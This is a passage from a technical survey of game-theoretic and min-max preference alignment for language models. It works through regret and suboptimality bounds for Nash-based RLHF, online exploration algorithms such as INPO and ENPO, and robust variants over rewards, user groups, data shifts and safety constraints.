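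In a game, the opponent's policy is wrong too, so these errors could feed on each other. Zhang and colleagues rule this out with the symmetry of the game. For win rates, we can see the effect in one identity. Let π̂ be the equilibrium of the fitted game, with win rates P̂, and π_β the true regularised equilibrium. Both satisfy the fixed-point formula for a regularised equilibrium. Subtracting the logarithms of the two formulas and averaging under π̂ minus π_β gives

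β [ KL(π̂ ‖ π_β) + KL(π_β ‖ π̂) ] = P̂(π̂ ≻ π_β) − P(π̂ ≻ π_β).

The terms that compare a policy with itself equal 1/2 in both games, so they cancel. The right-hand side then contains only the error in the win rate of π̂ against the true equilibrium. Pairing π̂ with the true equilibrium is again a unilateral deviation, so the proof needs unilateral coverage.

Now suppose the fitted win rate of every response against π_β is within e of the truth. The right-hand side is then at most e times the total change in probability between the two policies. By Pinsker's inequality, the left-hand side is at least β times the square of that change, so the change is at most e/β. Adding the loss from the opponent's best reply gives a penalised shortfall of at most

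e²/β + e²/(8β³).

At β = 0.1 this bound is 135e². An error of one percentage point gives a bound of 0.0135, and an error a tenth as large gives 0.000135. The pessimistic method's shortfall is at most e if all its remaining candidates are within e of the truth on the same win rates, so the squared bound is smaller when e is below about 0.007.

So the penalty contributes only powers of 1/β. The exponential factors enter when we use data from the reference policy to bound e for responses that it rarely gives. A dataset that covers deviations from the equilibrium would avoid these factors, but collecting one requires some idea of where the equilibrium is.

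Zhang and colleagues also prove that if T rounds of self-play replace the exact solution of the fitted game, the final policy keeps the 1/n guarantee with an additional optimisation error of order 1/√T.

### Solving a small game for each prompt

Logged data can also train a preference model that a system consults when it answers a prompt, without changing the language model. Hosseini and colleagues propose two methods that work this way. Nash Mirror Descent runs optimistic self-play over N sampled responses. Best-of-Nash solves the same N-by-N game exactly by linear programming, which is slower for large N, and picks a response at random according to the solution.

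The bounds for Best-of-Nash and Nash Mirror Descent depend on two quantities. The first, ε, is the root-mean-square error of the preference model on pairs of responses from the reference policy. The second is universal coverage, the largest average ratio π/π_ref that any policy can have. Best-of-Nash has a duality gap of at most 3ε times universal coverage if N is at least 4 ln(2/ε) times universal coverage. For Nash Mirror Descent, the factor of 3 becomes 5.

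They also prove that no algorithm can do much better with the same information. Their example has K equally likely responses. According to the preference model, the first response beats each of the others by a small margin and all other pairs tie. In truth, either the first response beats the second by an even larger margin, or the second narrowly beats the first. The model's average error is the same in both cases, and any policy has a gap of at least ε times universal coverage divided by 2.8 in one of them.

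A single badly estimated pair of responses causes the entire gap. With 1,000 responses, one wrong entry among a million barely affects the average, so ε can be as low as 0.0005 even though the unavoidable gap is 1/6. According to Hosseini and colleagues, the best possible error with a reward model is proportional to the square root of the coverage of the policy we want to match. For general preferences, it is proportional to universal coverage, without the square root.

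Universal coverage equals 1/p, where p is the smallest probability the reference policy assigns to any response. The average ratio for a policy π is the sum of π(y)²/π_ref(y) over all responses. This sum is at most 1/p, and a policy that always gives the response least likely under the reference policy reaches that value.

For the 80/10/10 policy it is 10. With a preference-model error of 0.01, Best-of-Nash is then guaranteed a duality gap of at most 0.3 if it draws at least 212 responses. If any response has a probability below about 3%, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative, because a duality gap cannot exceed 1. There are about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so the least likely one has a probability of at most 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. A useful bound would need a preference-model error below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ and more than 10⁵⁰⁰ sampled responses.

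The lower bound describes the worst preference table consistent with a given average error, so it does not imply that the methods fail on real text. Hosseini and colleagues tested both methods with 64 responses per prompt from an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Another language model compared the chosen responses with each dataset's reference answers on 100 prompts per dataset.

| Dataset | Unmodified model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
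|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

These gains are clear, but they took 2,016 pairwise comparisons per prompt. They are also gains in win rate against one fixed set of answers, whereas the duality gap depends on the strongest possible opponent. That opponent may be a response the model would almost never produce, in which case neither the 64 samples nor a preference model trained on similar responses would reveal it.

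## How many new comparisons are needed when the model gathers its own data?

A fixed dataset of comparisons may lack the response that would expose a policy's weakness. If raters are still available, an algorithm can request new comparisons, but it must choose which ones. Raters usually compare the current policy's own responses, so once the policy stops giving a particular response, the algorithm gets no new evidence about that response.

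Suppose an algorithm produces policies π_1 to π_T, one per round, and collects votes in every round. The shortfall of π_t against its worst opponent is

S_t = 1/2 − min over π′ of J_β(π_t, π′),

which is half its penalised duality gap. Regret in this section means the sum of S_t over all rounds. For self-play with exact win rates, regret was measured against one fixed policy, whereas here the worst opponent can change every round, so the sum is at least as large. An average shortfall of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds if the regret is √T, but only about 650 if it is log T.

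Most of the methods below fit a preference function P̂_t to the votes so far and play the regularised equilibrium of the estimated game. Let ν_t be the true worst opponent of this policy π_t. In the estimated game, π_t has a payoff of at least 1/2 against every opponent, including ν_t. The KL penalties are the same in both games, so

S_t ≤ P̂_t(π_t ≻ ν_t) − P(π_t ≻ ν_t).

The algorithm therefore needs an accurate estimate of one number, the win rate of π_t against ν_t. This is hard to estimate because ν_t depends on the true preferences, which are unknown.

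### Searching for the worst opponent

Ye and colleagues add a second policy, the explorer, whose job is to find opponents against which the estimate is unreliable. A minimax oracle first computes π_t. For every possible opponent π′ and every candidate preference function Q, the algorithm then divides

|Q(π_t ≻ π′) − P̂_t(π_t ≻ π′)|

by the typical disagreement between Q and P̂_t on past comparisons. A large ratio means that Q fits the old votes about as well as P̂_t does but predicts a different result against π′. The opponent with the largest ratio becomes the explorer, and raters compare its responses with those of π_t. Regret counts only π_t, so bad responses from the explorer cost nothing.

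Such surprises can't continue indefinitely, because the eluder coefficient d bounds the sum of the squared ratios, each capped at one, over all rounds. With three responses there are only three pairs, so d is about three, up to a logarithmic factor. For free text, d is small only if votes on some responses make votes on others much easier to predict. Once the number of rounds T is at least 2d, some round has a squared ratio of at most 1/2, and in that round a large error against any opponent can't go undetected.

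With M candidate functions and a failure probability of δ, the theorem requires 18T log(2TM/δ)/ε² comparisons in each of T rounds to find a policy with a shortfall of at most ε. If d is 10, M is a million, and ε and δ are both 0.05, this comes to about 59 million comparisons over 20 rounds. The offline bound for the same accuracy was about five million in the cycle, but it needed data that already covered the equilibrium's challengers. The online bounds on rounds and comparisons do not depend on β. Wu and colleagues note in their work on greedy sampling that the theorem implies a regret of order √T.

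Searching over all opponents and preference functions is not feasible for a neural network. In their experiments, Ye and colleagues instead drew four responses from the current policy and used the winner of a small tournament as the explorer's response. This method cannot find responses that the current policy almost never gives.

### Why greedy play works at all

Wu and colleagues drop the explorer. Each round compares one response from π_t with one from the reference policy, refits the preference function by maximum likelihood, and plays the equilibrium of the new estimate. They prove that the regret is at most of order

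exp(1/β) d log(MT/δ).

Greedy algorithms normally fail in problems like this. One that always picks the slot machine with the best record may try a good machine once, lose, and never return to it. The KL penalty prevents this by keeping both π_t and its worst opponent ν_t within a factor of exp(1/β) of the reference policy, as in the offline case. So however wrong the estimate is, π_t still has some chance of giving every response, and ν_t can't rely on responses that are missing from the data.

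The protection weakens quickly as β falls. With the 80/10/10 reference policy, greedy play is guaranteed to compare B with C in an average of at least one round in 136 when β = 1, but only one in 1.1 million when β = 0.1.

The logarithm comes from the curvature of the penalty, as do the offline 1/n rates. The shortfall after t comparisons shrinks like 1/t, so the regret, which is the sum of these shortfalls up to T, grows like log T. Without the curvature, the shortfall would shrink like 1/√t and the regret would grow like √T.

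At β = 0.1, the factor exp(1/β) keeps the bound above √T until T reaches about 340 billion comparisons, even ignoring all other constants. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, apply the proof to their own model and get a factor of exp(9/β), which would be about 10³⁹ at the same β.

In Wu and colleagues' simulations, which used six responses and β = 1, the regret of greedy play grew at nearly the same rate as that of more elaborate exploration methods and ended slightly higher. But exp(1/β) is only 2.7 at β = 1, so the simulations are little evidence of how greedy play performs at the values of β that people use for language models. Their theorem for Bradley-Terry preferences has the same form, including the exponential factor.

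### The generalised bilinear model

Lee and colleagues show that fast rates don't depend on the KL divergence in particular. They assume that each response has a known vector φ(y) of d features and that

P(y ≻ y′) = σ( φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′) ),

where Θ is an unknown d × d matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of the score, so the two win rates sum to one. This is the generalised bilinear preference model. It is a low-rank model if a few pairs of directions in feature space account for all of Θ.

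One pair of features is enough to represent the 0.75 cycle. If A, B and C are equally spaced around a circle, and the score is 1.27 times the sine of the angle from the first response to the second, then each response beats the next with probability 0.75. A Bradley-Terry reward also needs only two features, the reward itself and a constant, because r(y) · 1 − 1 · r(y′) has the required form.

Their main lemma bounds the shortfall by the squared estimation error. For the KL penalty, a short version of the argument uses two quantities. Let e be the largest error in the estimated win rate of π_t against any single response, and let D be the sum of the absolute differences in probability between π_t and ν_t. The estimate is exactly right when π_t plays itself, because both win rates are 1/2. Moving from π_t to ν_t can therefore add an error of at most eD, so S_t ≤ eD. The shortfall also equals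 β KL(π_t ‖ ν_t), which is at least βD²/2 by Pinsker's inequality. Together these give

S_t ≤ 2e²/β.

The argument uses only the fact that the KL penalty grows at least quadratically with the distance between policies. Any strongly convex penalty has this property, including the χ² divergence and negative entropy. When β is very small, the simpler bound S_t ≤ e is better and gives √T regret again.

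Lee and colleagues then analyse greedy play in which the second response comes from a fixed exploration policy. Its features must vary by at least C_min in every direction. Up to constants from the logistic function, the regret is at most of the order of the smaller of

d⁴ (log T)² / (β C_min) and d² √T log T / √C_min.

Neither bound is exponential in 1/β. But C_min can't exceed 1/d, so with d = 100 features, both bounds are larger than T until T reaches at least ten billion.

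The greedy theorem does not use low rank. A second algorithm uses it by exploring for T₀ rounds, fitting a low-rank matrix, and playing that matrix's equilibrium from then on. Exploration adds at most about T₀ to the regret, and the remaining rounds add about T/(βT₀) in total, so the best T₀ is of order √(T/β). Such two-phase methods usually have regret of order T^(2/3), and the squared-error bound improves this to √T. With rank 2r, the regret bound is of order √(rT/β)/C_min². It has no separate factor of d, although 1/C_min² is at least d².

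Low rank does not improve the eluder-based bounds. Lee and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension, which is closely related to the coefficient d above, can grow quadratically with the number of features even at rank two. A rank-two matrix can involve just one pair of features, and an algorithm may have to check every pair to find that one.

Nan and colleagues say that Lee and colleagues' result still depends exponentially on 1/β. The theorem as stated has no explicit exponential factor, but C_min can introduce one. If every response has its own feature and exploration uses the reference policy, C_min is the probability of the rarest response.

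### How INPO gets stuck

INPO fits each new policy by regression on votes between the current policy's responses, and needs neither a minimax oracle nor a preference model. It converges linearly with exact win rates, but Nan and colleagues prove that this guarantee doesn't hold when INPO learns from votes, where it can need a number of comparisons exponential in 1/β.

The example has a common response, a rare winner and a rare loser. The winner always beats the common response, the common response always beats the loser, and the winner and loser tie. The reference policy produces the winner and the loser with probability exp(−1/(4β)) each, which is about one in 270,000 at β = 0.02. Solving the equilibrium equation at that β gives probabilities of 79% for the winner, 18% for the loser and 3% for the common response.

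INPO starts from the reference policy, so at first nearly every pair consists of two copies of the common response. Such a pair contributes the same loss whatever the next policy is, so the reference policy remains a minimiser and, in the proof, INPO may select it. Gradient descent would also stay there, because the gradient is zero.

A pair contains a rare response with probability at most 4 exp(−1/(4β)). With n comparisons per round, the chance of seeing one in rounds 0 to T is at most n(T+1) times that. So if

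4n(T+1) ≤ δ exp(1/(4β)),

INPO stays at the reference policy throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.1, this means it has at least a 90% chance of having learned nothing after about 6,700 comparisons at β = 0.02, or about 1.8 billion at β = 0.01.

The shortfall is about 0.25 in every round, because an opponent that always gives the winner beats the reference policy almost every time and incurs a KL penalty of β × 1/(4β) = 0.25, whatever β is. With exact win rates and a step size of 0.04, the same update at β = 0.02 would make the winner as likely as the common response after about 870 rounds. The failure also isn't due to a small policy class, because the class in the example contains the equilibrium and the mirror-descent policies leading to it.

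The reference policy in this example changes with β. For a fixed reference policy, the wait before the model samples the good response depends on how rare that response is, and lowering β doesn't make it longer. A smaller β makes rarer responses worth finding. Against the common response, a winning response with probability p under the reference policy gains 0.5 in win rate but incurs a KL penalty of β log(1/p), so it is worth finding only if p is above about exp(−1/(2β)).

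Greedy play can get stuck in the same way. Suppose all responses tie under one candidate preference function. This candidate fits the votes perfectly until a rare response appears, and its equilibrium is the reference policy. At β = 0.02, the first informative pair takes about 67,000 rounds to appear on average. Wu and colleagues' bound for their algorithm must therefore include some exponential factor, although this example requires only exp(1/(4β)).

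### The same obstacle in online DPO

Nan and colleagues modelled their example on one that Xie and colleagues built for online DPO, which can miss a rare good response for the same reason. The problem is easier to fix under Bradley-Terry, where a response with a high reward is good against every opponent. XPO therefore only has to push the policy towards responses that the reference policy rarely gives. In a game, a response's value depends on the opponent, and the opponent that matters may give responses that neither the current policy nor the equilibrium gives, so an algorithm has to explore possible opponents as well as possible responses.

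### Two additions to INPO

Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), Nan and colleagues' algorithm, keeps INPO's mirror-descent target and adds two terms. To see what they do, let π*_t be the exact update from π_{t−1} and let π_t be the policy that the algorithm finds instead. Write g(y) for log π*_t(y) − log π_t(y), the error in the log-probability of y. For any rival π, the inexact update increases the KL divergence from π by the average of g over the rival's responses. That average equals

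[average of g under π_{t−1}] + [average of g under π − average of g under π_{t−1}].

The first addition, which controls the first bracket, is a supervised loss that falls as the new policy gives higher probability to fresh responses from π_{t−1}. Regression on pairs constrains only differences between log-probabilities, while this term limits the average error on the current policy's own responses. XPO uses a similar term with the opposite sign to drive exploration, but ENPO uses its term to keep the policy steady and the second addition to explore.

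The second addition, an explorer, controls the other bracket. ENPO looks for a sampling policy under which π_t and some other policy in the class disagree strongly relative to their disagreement on the pairs collected so far. The next batch pairs responses from this explorer with responses from an earlier policy. Ye and colleagues' explorer is similar, but ENPO uses disagreement between policies, so it needs no preference model. The search over pairs of policies is still a hard optimisation problem, though not a minimax one.

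In the three-response example, the exploring algorithm doesn't need the reference policy to produce the winning response. It can sample directly from policies in the class that produce that response often.

### What ENPO's bound costs

After T rounds, ENPO's regret is at most of order √T/β², up to logarithms and a complexity measure similar to the eluder coefficient. Regret here is T times the shortfall of the best candidate, rather than the sum of S_t, and the candidates are the policies from training and their mixture. The theorem therefore guarantees that at least one candidate is good, but finding the best one requires estimating their duality gaps.

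Later rounds also need more votes. Whenever the current policy changes, old win rates against it are out of date, so ENPO measures every stored response again. By round t it has stored about t² responses and collects t votes on each, so that round takes about t³ votes. Round 100 alone takes about a million. The total after T rounds is about T⁴/4, so the shortfall shrinks only like n^(−1/8), where n is the total number of votes, and halving it takes 256 times as many votes.

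The constants are also large. For β = 0.02 and the bound on log-ratios in the three-response example, the theorem guarantees a penalised duality gap of 0.1 only after about 2 × 10¹⁸ rounds, which require more than 10⁷² votes. INPO would probably come across the rare winner within a few hundred thousand comparisons. So the theorem shows that the exponential dependence on 1/β is avoidable, but not that ENPO needs fewer comparisons than INPO at this β. Nan and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the batch sizes.

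The theorem also needs the strong form of realisability, in which the finite policy class contains the exact mirror-descent update of each of its members, except those already very close to the equilibrium. In the three-response example, Nan and colleagues meet a version of this condition by putting the successive updates into the class one by one. A neural network offers no such guarantee, and the theorem doesn't say how the bound degrades when an update falls slightly outside the class. (A lighter version, DENPO, replaces the explorer search with a surrogate; see "Do language-model experiments bear the theory out?")

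### Logarithmic regret without the exponential

A variant called Bonus-Explorer ENPO (BENPO) brings back the minimax oracle and an explicit class of M preference functions. In return, Nan and colleagues prove that the sum of its duality gaps is at most of order

d log(MT/δ)/β.

At β = 0.02, 1/β is 50, while exp(1/β) in the bound for greedy play is about 5 × 10²¹. The greedy-play bound covers the policy of every round, unlike ENPO's bound.

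The main difference between BENPO and Ye and colleagues' algorithm is that BENPO explores by searching for individual responses to each prompt, while their explorer is a whole policy. In the bound S_t ≤ 2e²/β, e is the error against the single worst-estimated response, so an explorer that targets such responses reduces e directly. It also doesn't rely on the reference policy to produce them. For free text, however, the search runs over every possible response.

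According to Nan and colleagues, every known algorithm with logarithmic regret for these games relies on a minimax oracle. It is an open question whether ordinary optimisation alone can achieve logarithmic regret.

The table omits logarithmic factors in the dependence on β and the function class. T is the number of rounds. Each round contains one comparison in greedy play but many in Ye and colleagues' algorithm and ENPO.

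| Method | Regret | Oracle needed | Dependence on β | Function class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | √T, implied by the theorem | Minimax oracle and explorer search | None | Finite class of preference functions |
| Greedy play, Wu and colleagues | log T | Minimax oracle | exp(1/β) | Finite class of preference functions |
| Greedy play, Lee and colleagues | Smaller of (log T)² and √T log T | Minimax oracle | 1/β for the first, none for the second | Bilinear model with covered features |
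| Explore, then commit, Lee and colleagues | √T | Minimax oracle, used once | 1/√β | Low-rank bilinear model with covered features |
| INPO | Can grow like T until comparisons reach the order of exp(1/(4β)) | Regression only | Exponential in the worst case | Finite policy class containing nearly all its updates |
| ENPO | √T, for the best candidate | Regression and explorer search | 1/β² | Finite policy class containing nearly all its updates |
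| BENPO | log T | Minimax oracle and search over responses | 1/β | Finite class of preference functions |

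## What is guaranteed when the adversary controls the reward, the user group or the data?

In the preference game, the adversary is a rival policy. Other min-max methods let the adversary choose something the developers don't know, such as the true reward, the users the model will serve, the data it will later be given, or the preference table. The trained policy then has a guarantee for every choice the adversary could have made, but it usually does somewhat worse in the case that holds than a policy trained for that case alone.

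### The worst reward that fits the data

Suppose there are three responses, and the whole dataset is one comparison in which A beat B. Any policy that never gives B and sometimes gives A minimises the DPO loss. A policy that gives C half the time therefore does as well as one that always gives A, although nobody has compared C with anything. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, use this example to motivate a method in which an adversary picks the reward. It solves

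max over π, min over r, of ω E[r(x,y) − r(x,y₀) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L(r),

where y comes from π, y₀ comes from a fixed baseline policy, and L(r) is the average negative log-likelihood of the votes under a Bradley-Terry model with reward r. The weight ω sets how much freedom the adversary has.

The adversary chooses a reward that makes π look bad compared with the baseline, but the objective penalises rewards that fit the votes poorly. The adversary can lower the reward of C without penalty, because no vote concerns C, but lowering the reward of A reduces the likelihood of the votes and is penalised. As in χPO, this pessimism prevents the policy from benefiting from a high reward that the votes don't support.

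### How the adversary becomes a supervised loss

Solving this problem directly would mean finding a new worst reward for every policy. Liu and colleagues instead exchange the max and the min, so that the policy replies to a fixed reward r. The best reply is the closed-form policy π_r, and the policy's part of the objective becomes β log Z(x). The baseline's part is

−r(x,y₀) = −β log(π_r(y₀|x)/π_ref(y₀|x)) − β log Z(x).

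The two log Z terms cancel. If we write the votes' likelihood in terms of π_r as well, we get, up to a constant,

L_DPO(π) − ωβ E log π(y₀|x).

This objective is the DPO loss plus a supervised loss on the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues use the dataset's preferred responses as the baseline, so optimising against the adversary amounts to the common practice of training on those responses while running DPO.

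Exchanging the max and min requires a compact set of candidate rewards and a form of convexity. For any two candidates and any weighting of them, the set must contain a candidate that is at least as good for the adversary, against every policy, as the weighted average of the two. A set that contains all averages of its members meets this condition, because L(r) is convex and the other terms are linear in r. The KL penalty makes the best policy for a given reward unique, so the policy found after the exchange also solves the original problem.

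Convexity of the reward class changes the result in the four-response example on which DPO failed. There the class contained the true reward and one that swaps the rewards of the excellent and poor responses. The supervised loss is the same for both, because they lead to the same probabilities for the common responses. A convex class also contains their average, which gives both rare responses a reward of 0.5. The average fits a dataset without rare responses equally well and has a lower supervised loss. At β = 0.05 the resulting policy gives the decent response 99.8% of the time and has an average reward of 0.50, compared with 0.02 under the swapped reward. However, this pessimistic policy gives up the chance of the 0.98 that DPO would have achieved if it had happened to pick the true reward.

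Averaging two rewards is equivalent to averaging the log-probabilities of the corresponding policies and renormalising. A neural network of fixed size generally can't represent the result exactly, so the equivalence is only approximate for the models people train.

### The suboptimality bound

Let π* be any comparator policy, r′ the adversary's choice against it, and r* the true reward. The trained policy π̂ has the best worst case, so its objective under r* is at least as high as that of π* under r′. Rearranging this gives

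J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (error of r′ on π* against the baseline) + (L(r*) − L(r′))/ω + β KL(π* ‖ π_ref).

Let e be the root-mean-square error of r′ on the data. The first term is at most C·e, where C is a coverage coefficient. The second term is negative when e is large, because a reward that is wrong on the data fits the votes worse by an amount proportional to e². The sum is therefore at most of order ωC², plus statistical noise of order 1/(ωn). With ω proportional to 1/√n, both parts of this bound shrink like 1/√n. As with χPO, the bound does not depend on the coverage of π̂.

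For M candidate rewards between 0 and R, n comparisons and a failure probability of δ, Liu and colleagues set β = 1/√n and prove a shortfall of at most

[ √6 (1 + e^R)² (C² + 1) √log(M/δ) + 4 KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ] / (4√n).

Each candidate reward has an average error on pairs from π* and the baseline, and a root-mean-square error on the dataset. C is the largest ratio of the first error to the second over all candidate rewards. C² is at most the average probability ratio between those pairs and the data. The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the candidate rewards include the true one.

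The bound requires about 4.4 million comparisons for a shortfall of 0.05 when R = 1, C² = 2, δ = 0.05, there are a million candidates, and the comparator always gives a response that has probability one half under the reference policy. If R = 5, it requires about 450 billion comparisons for a shortfall of 0.25, which is the same fraction of R, because of the factor (1 + e^R)².

In the experiments, the combined loss did not reduce ordinary performance, and its advantage over DPO was small. GPT-4 rated its responses above DPO's 56% of the time for one seven-billion-parameter model and 54% for another. Each figure comes from 150 prompts, so the standard error is about four percentage points. The combined loss clearly reduced DPO's tendency to lower the probability of preferred responses.

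### Pessimism with fresh comparisons

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2025) uses the same kind of adversary in an online algorithm. In each round, the algorithm keeps every reward whose likelihood on the votes so far is close to the highest. It then selects the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the previous policy across these rewards. The previous policy is itself a candidate, with an improvement of zero, so the selected policy's worst-case improvement is never negative. As long as the true reward remains in the set, no round makes the policy worse.

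Pessimism alone could stop the policy from improving, so the algorithm also uses a second policy, the explorer. The explorer is the policy whose advantage over the previous one is most uncertain, and raters compare one response from each. The new policy's shortfall is at most the uncertainty about the optimal policy's advantage over the previous one. That uncertainty is no larger than the uncertainty about the explorer's advantage, so the shortfall is small when the explorer's advantage is fairly certain.

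Jia assumes that the reward is a linear function of d known features and proves that the total shortfall over K rounds is at most of order κd√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better than order d√K. The factor κ is one over the smallest slope of the logistic function across the possible reward differences. It is about 5 if those differences stay below 1 and about 150 if they reach 5. If each of H tokens has its own reward, the upper bound becomes κdH^(3/2)√K and the lower bound becomes dH√K.

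With 100 features and rewards that differ by at most 1, the bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.05 after about 100 million comparisons, ignoring constant factors. It has no coverage coefficient because the explorer collects the data it needs, but finding that explorer requires searching over all policies.

### One policy for groups that disagree

When the adversary picks the user group, the uncertainty is about whom the policy should serve. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) first proves that a single reward must serve some groups badly. Let Δ be the total variation distance between a group's preferences and those of another group, minus the largest such distance for any remaining group. If the group makes up a share s of the population, its loss in penalised reward, compared with a policy trained for it alone, is at least proportional to Δ(1 − s)/β². The guaranteed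 loss is therefore largest for small, distinctive groups. The proof sketch, however, seems to give the square of Δ(1 − s), which is a weaker bound.

Their remedy maximises the penalised reward of the worst-off group. Suppose 80% of users value response A at ln 3 and response B at 0, the other 20% value them the reverse way, and the reference policy gives each response half the time. At β = 0.1, the two approaches compare as follows.

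| Training | Probability of A | Majority's penalised reward | Minority's penalised reward | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 99.8% | 1.03 | −0.07 | 0.81 |
| Worst-off group | 50% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The groups want opposite things, so the max-min guarantee raises the minority's reward by 0.61 but lowers the majority's by 0.48, and average reward falls by a third. The max-min policy would be the same if the minority made up only 1% of users, and the average would then fall by almost half.

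In practice the algorithm isn't given each group's reward, so Chakraborty and colleagues estimate the rewards by alternating between assigning each user to the reward that best fits that user's votes and refitting the rewards. They then update the policy towards whichever group it currently serves worst. Their theorem concerns the single-reward method, and they support the max-min algorithm with experiments.

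In one test, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with a single reward on a 10:1 mixture of majority and minority users beat its base model 55% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The max-min model's win rates were 57.5% and 60%, respectively. The majority showed no loss, but the test used only 50 prompts.

### Weighting the group with the highest loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the idea directly to the DPO loss by minimising the largest loss of any group. An adversary uses mirror descent to shift weight towards the groups with the highest losses, while the policy takes gradient steps on the weighted loss.

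The guarantee requires a convex problem. Ramesh and colleagues assume a log-linear policy, whose log-probabilities are linear in the trainable parameters before normalisation. A language model has this form when training changes only its last layer. The DPO loss is then convex in the parameters and the payoff is linear in the group weights, so an equilibrium exists.

The regret argument from self-play also gives a convergence rate in this setting. If losses and gradients are bounded, the policy's gradient steps and the adversary's multiplicative updates both have regret of order √T, so the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/√T. In this setting, unlike in a deep network, averaging the parameters gives a single usable policy, although the published algorithm returns the final parameters. The constants are larger when a group is rare, because the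 algorithm scales up the updates from that group's comparisons. If a group supplies 1% of the data, its updates are 100 times as large as they would be without scaling.

Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, this method identifies the user's group in the prompt. A tabular policy with unlimited data could then satisfy each group separately, whatever the weights, and protecting the worst-off group would not reduce performance for the others. The weights matter when the policy class is too limited to satisfy every group at once or when some groups have little data.

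However, a group can have a high loss even when the policy serves it well. If one group's votes split 55:45, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.688 on them. A group whose votes split 90:10 could reach 0.325, but lowering its loss below 0.688 does not improve the worst-group objective. The model reaches 0.688 on that group by predicting a win rate of 50.3%, when the true rate is 90%. When the policy class forces a trade-off, the method may therefore fit the noisy group slightly better at the expense of the group with clear preferences. Ramesh and colleagues warn that the max-min objective can lower average performance, and they offer a compromise between the worst-case and average losses. More generally, Cai and colleagues observe that methods for balancing groups depend strongly on which measure of welfare they optimise.

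### When the data shift

Group weighting is a special case of distributionally robust optimisation, in which the adversary may replace the training distribution with any distribution in an ambiguity set. In group weighting, this set contains all mixtures of the groups' datasets. Distributionally robust DPO minimises the worst-case DPO loss over a set of distributions near the training data.

If KL divergence measures the distance and the radius is b, the worst expected loss has a standard closed form:

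min over λ > 0 of λb + λ log E exp(ℓ/λ),

where ℓ is the DPO loss on one comparison. The adversary multiplies the weight of each comparison by exp(ℓ/λ), so the comparisons that the policy predicts worst count most. Suppose half of them have a loss of 0.3 and half a loss of 0.7. With b = 0.02, the adversary can change the 50:50 weighting to 40:60 and raise the average loss from 0.50 to 0.54.

This protects users whose votes are in the data but rare. It also gives more weight to mistaken votes, since a surprising vote from an unusual user looks the same as one from a careless user. A KL ball contains only reweightings of the existing data, so it offers no protection against kinds of prompts that are missing from the data. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* points out that the existing robust versions of DPO still assume Bradley-Terry. They therefore protect against a change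 in the data but not against preferences that violate Bradley-Terry.

Even without an adversary over the data, training gives some protection against changes in how common each prompt is. Liu and colleagues show that if no prompt becomes more than c times as common as in training, the bound for their combined loss grows by at most a factor of c. This is because the bound compares the trained policy with one that gives the best response to every prompt. That policy's advantage isn't negative on any prompt, so reweighting the prompts can't multiply the average advantage by more than c. If medical questions rise from 1% to 20% of prompts and other topics shrink, c is 20.

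### Constraints as an adversary

An adversary can also enforce a constraint, such as a minimum average safety score. Let s(x,y) be the score and m the minimum. The constrained problem is

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ(E[s(x,y)] − m).

The adversary raises the multiplier λ while the policy violates the constraint. For a fixed λ, the best policy is proportional to π_ref exp((r + λs)/β), the usual closed form with r + λs as the reward. For a tabular policy, the objective is concave and the constraint is linear, so we can exchange the max and the min if some policy strictly satisfies the constraint.

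Suppose a helpful response has reward 1 and safety 0, a cautious one has reward 0.5 and safety 1, and both are equally likely under the reference policy. At β = 0.1, the unconstrained policy gives the helpful response 99% of the time. Requiring an average safety of at least 0.9 cuts the average reward from almost 1 to 0.55, and the Lagrange multiplier on this constraint is 0.72. The multiplier is the rate at which the penalised reward falls as the required safety rises, so raising the minimum by 0.01 lowers the penalised reward by about 0.007.

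Algorithms for such problems update the policy and the Lagrange multiplier together. The payoff is linear in the multiplier, so the only curvature comes from the policy's KL penalty, and there is little of it when β is small. Optimistic updates are a natural remedy, as they were for the spirals in self-play.

### An adversary that rewrites the preference table

The methods above for rewards, groups and shifted comparisons all rely on Bradley-Terry. *Robust Nash Alignment* allows general preferences and lets the adversary choose both the rival policy and the preference table. The table must stay within a radius b of an estimated one, where distance is the KL divergence between the estimated and chosen vote probabilities, summed over all pairs of responses. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can move one 50:50 pair by 22 percentage points, or many pairs by less.

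A case with two responses shows the trade-off in hedging. Suppose A beats B 53% of the time according to the estimate, so the Nash policy always gives A. A radius of 0.01 allows any win rate between about 46% and 60%, so this policy may win only 46% of the time against B. A policy that gives A 71% of the time has a worst-case win rate of 47.1%, which is the best possible. If the estimate is right, though, this hedged policy wins 49.1% of the time against "always A", while the Nash policy wins 50%.

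### Why the exact problem is hard

If both policies are fixed, finding the worst table is a convex problem. The difficulty arises when the adversary picks the table and the rival together. The rival's best reply to each table has a closed form, and substituting it leaves a function that is concave in the table. Minimising a concave function over a convex set is NP-hard in general, because the minimum lies on the boundary, where there can be many separate local minima. The paper doesn't prove that this particular problem is NP-hard.

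The rival's KL penalty makes the exact problem hard to solve. Without it, the rival's best reply is always a single response, so we could solve one convex problem for each of the N responses and take the worst result. This would be practical when N is small. The paper keeps the penalty and replaces the exact problem with an easier one.

### The four-player proxy

The proxy turns the limit on the table into a price γ, as in the constrained problem. Four players then share one payoff,

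J_β(π, ν; P) + γ (distance of P from the estimate − b).

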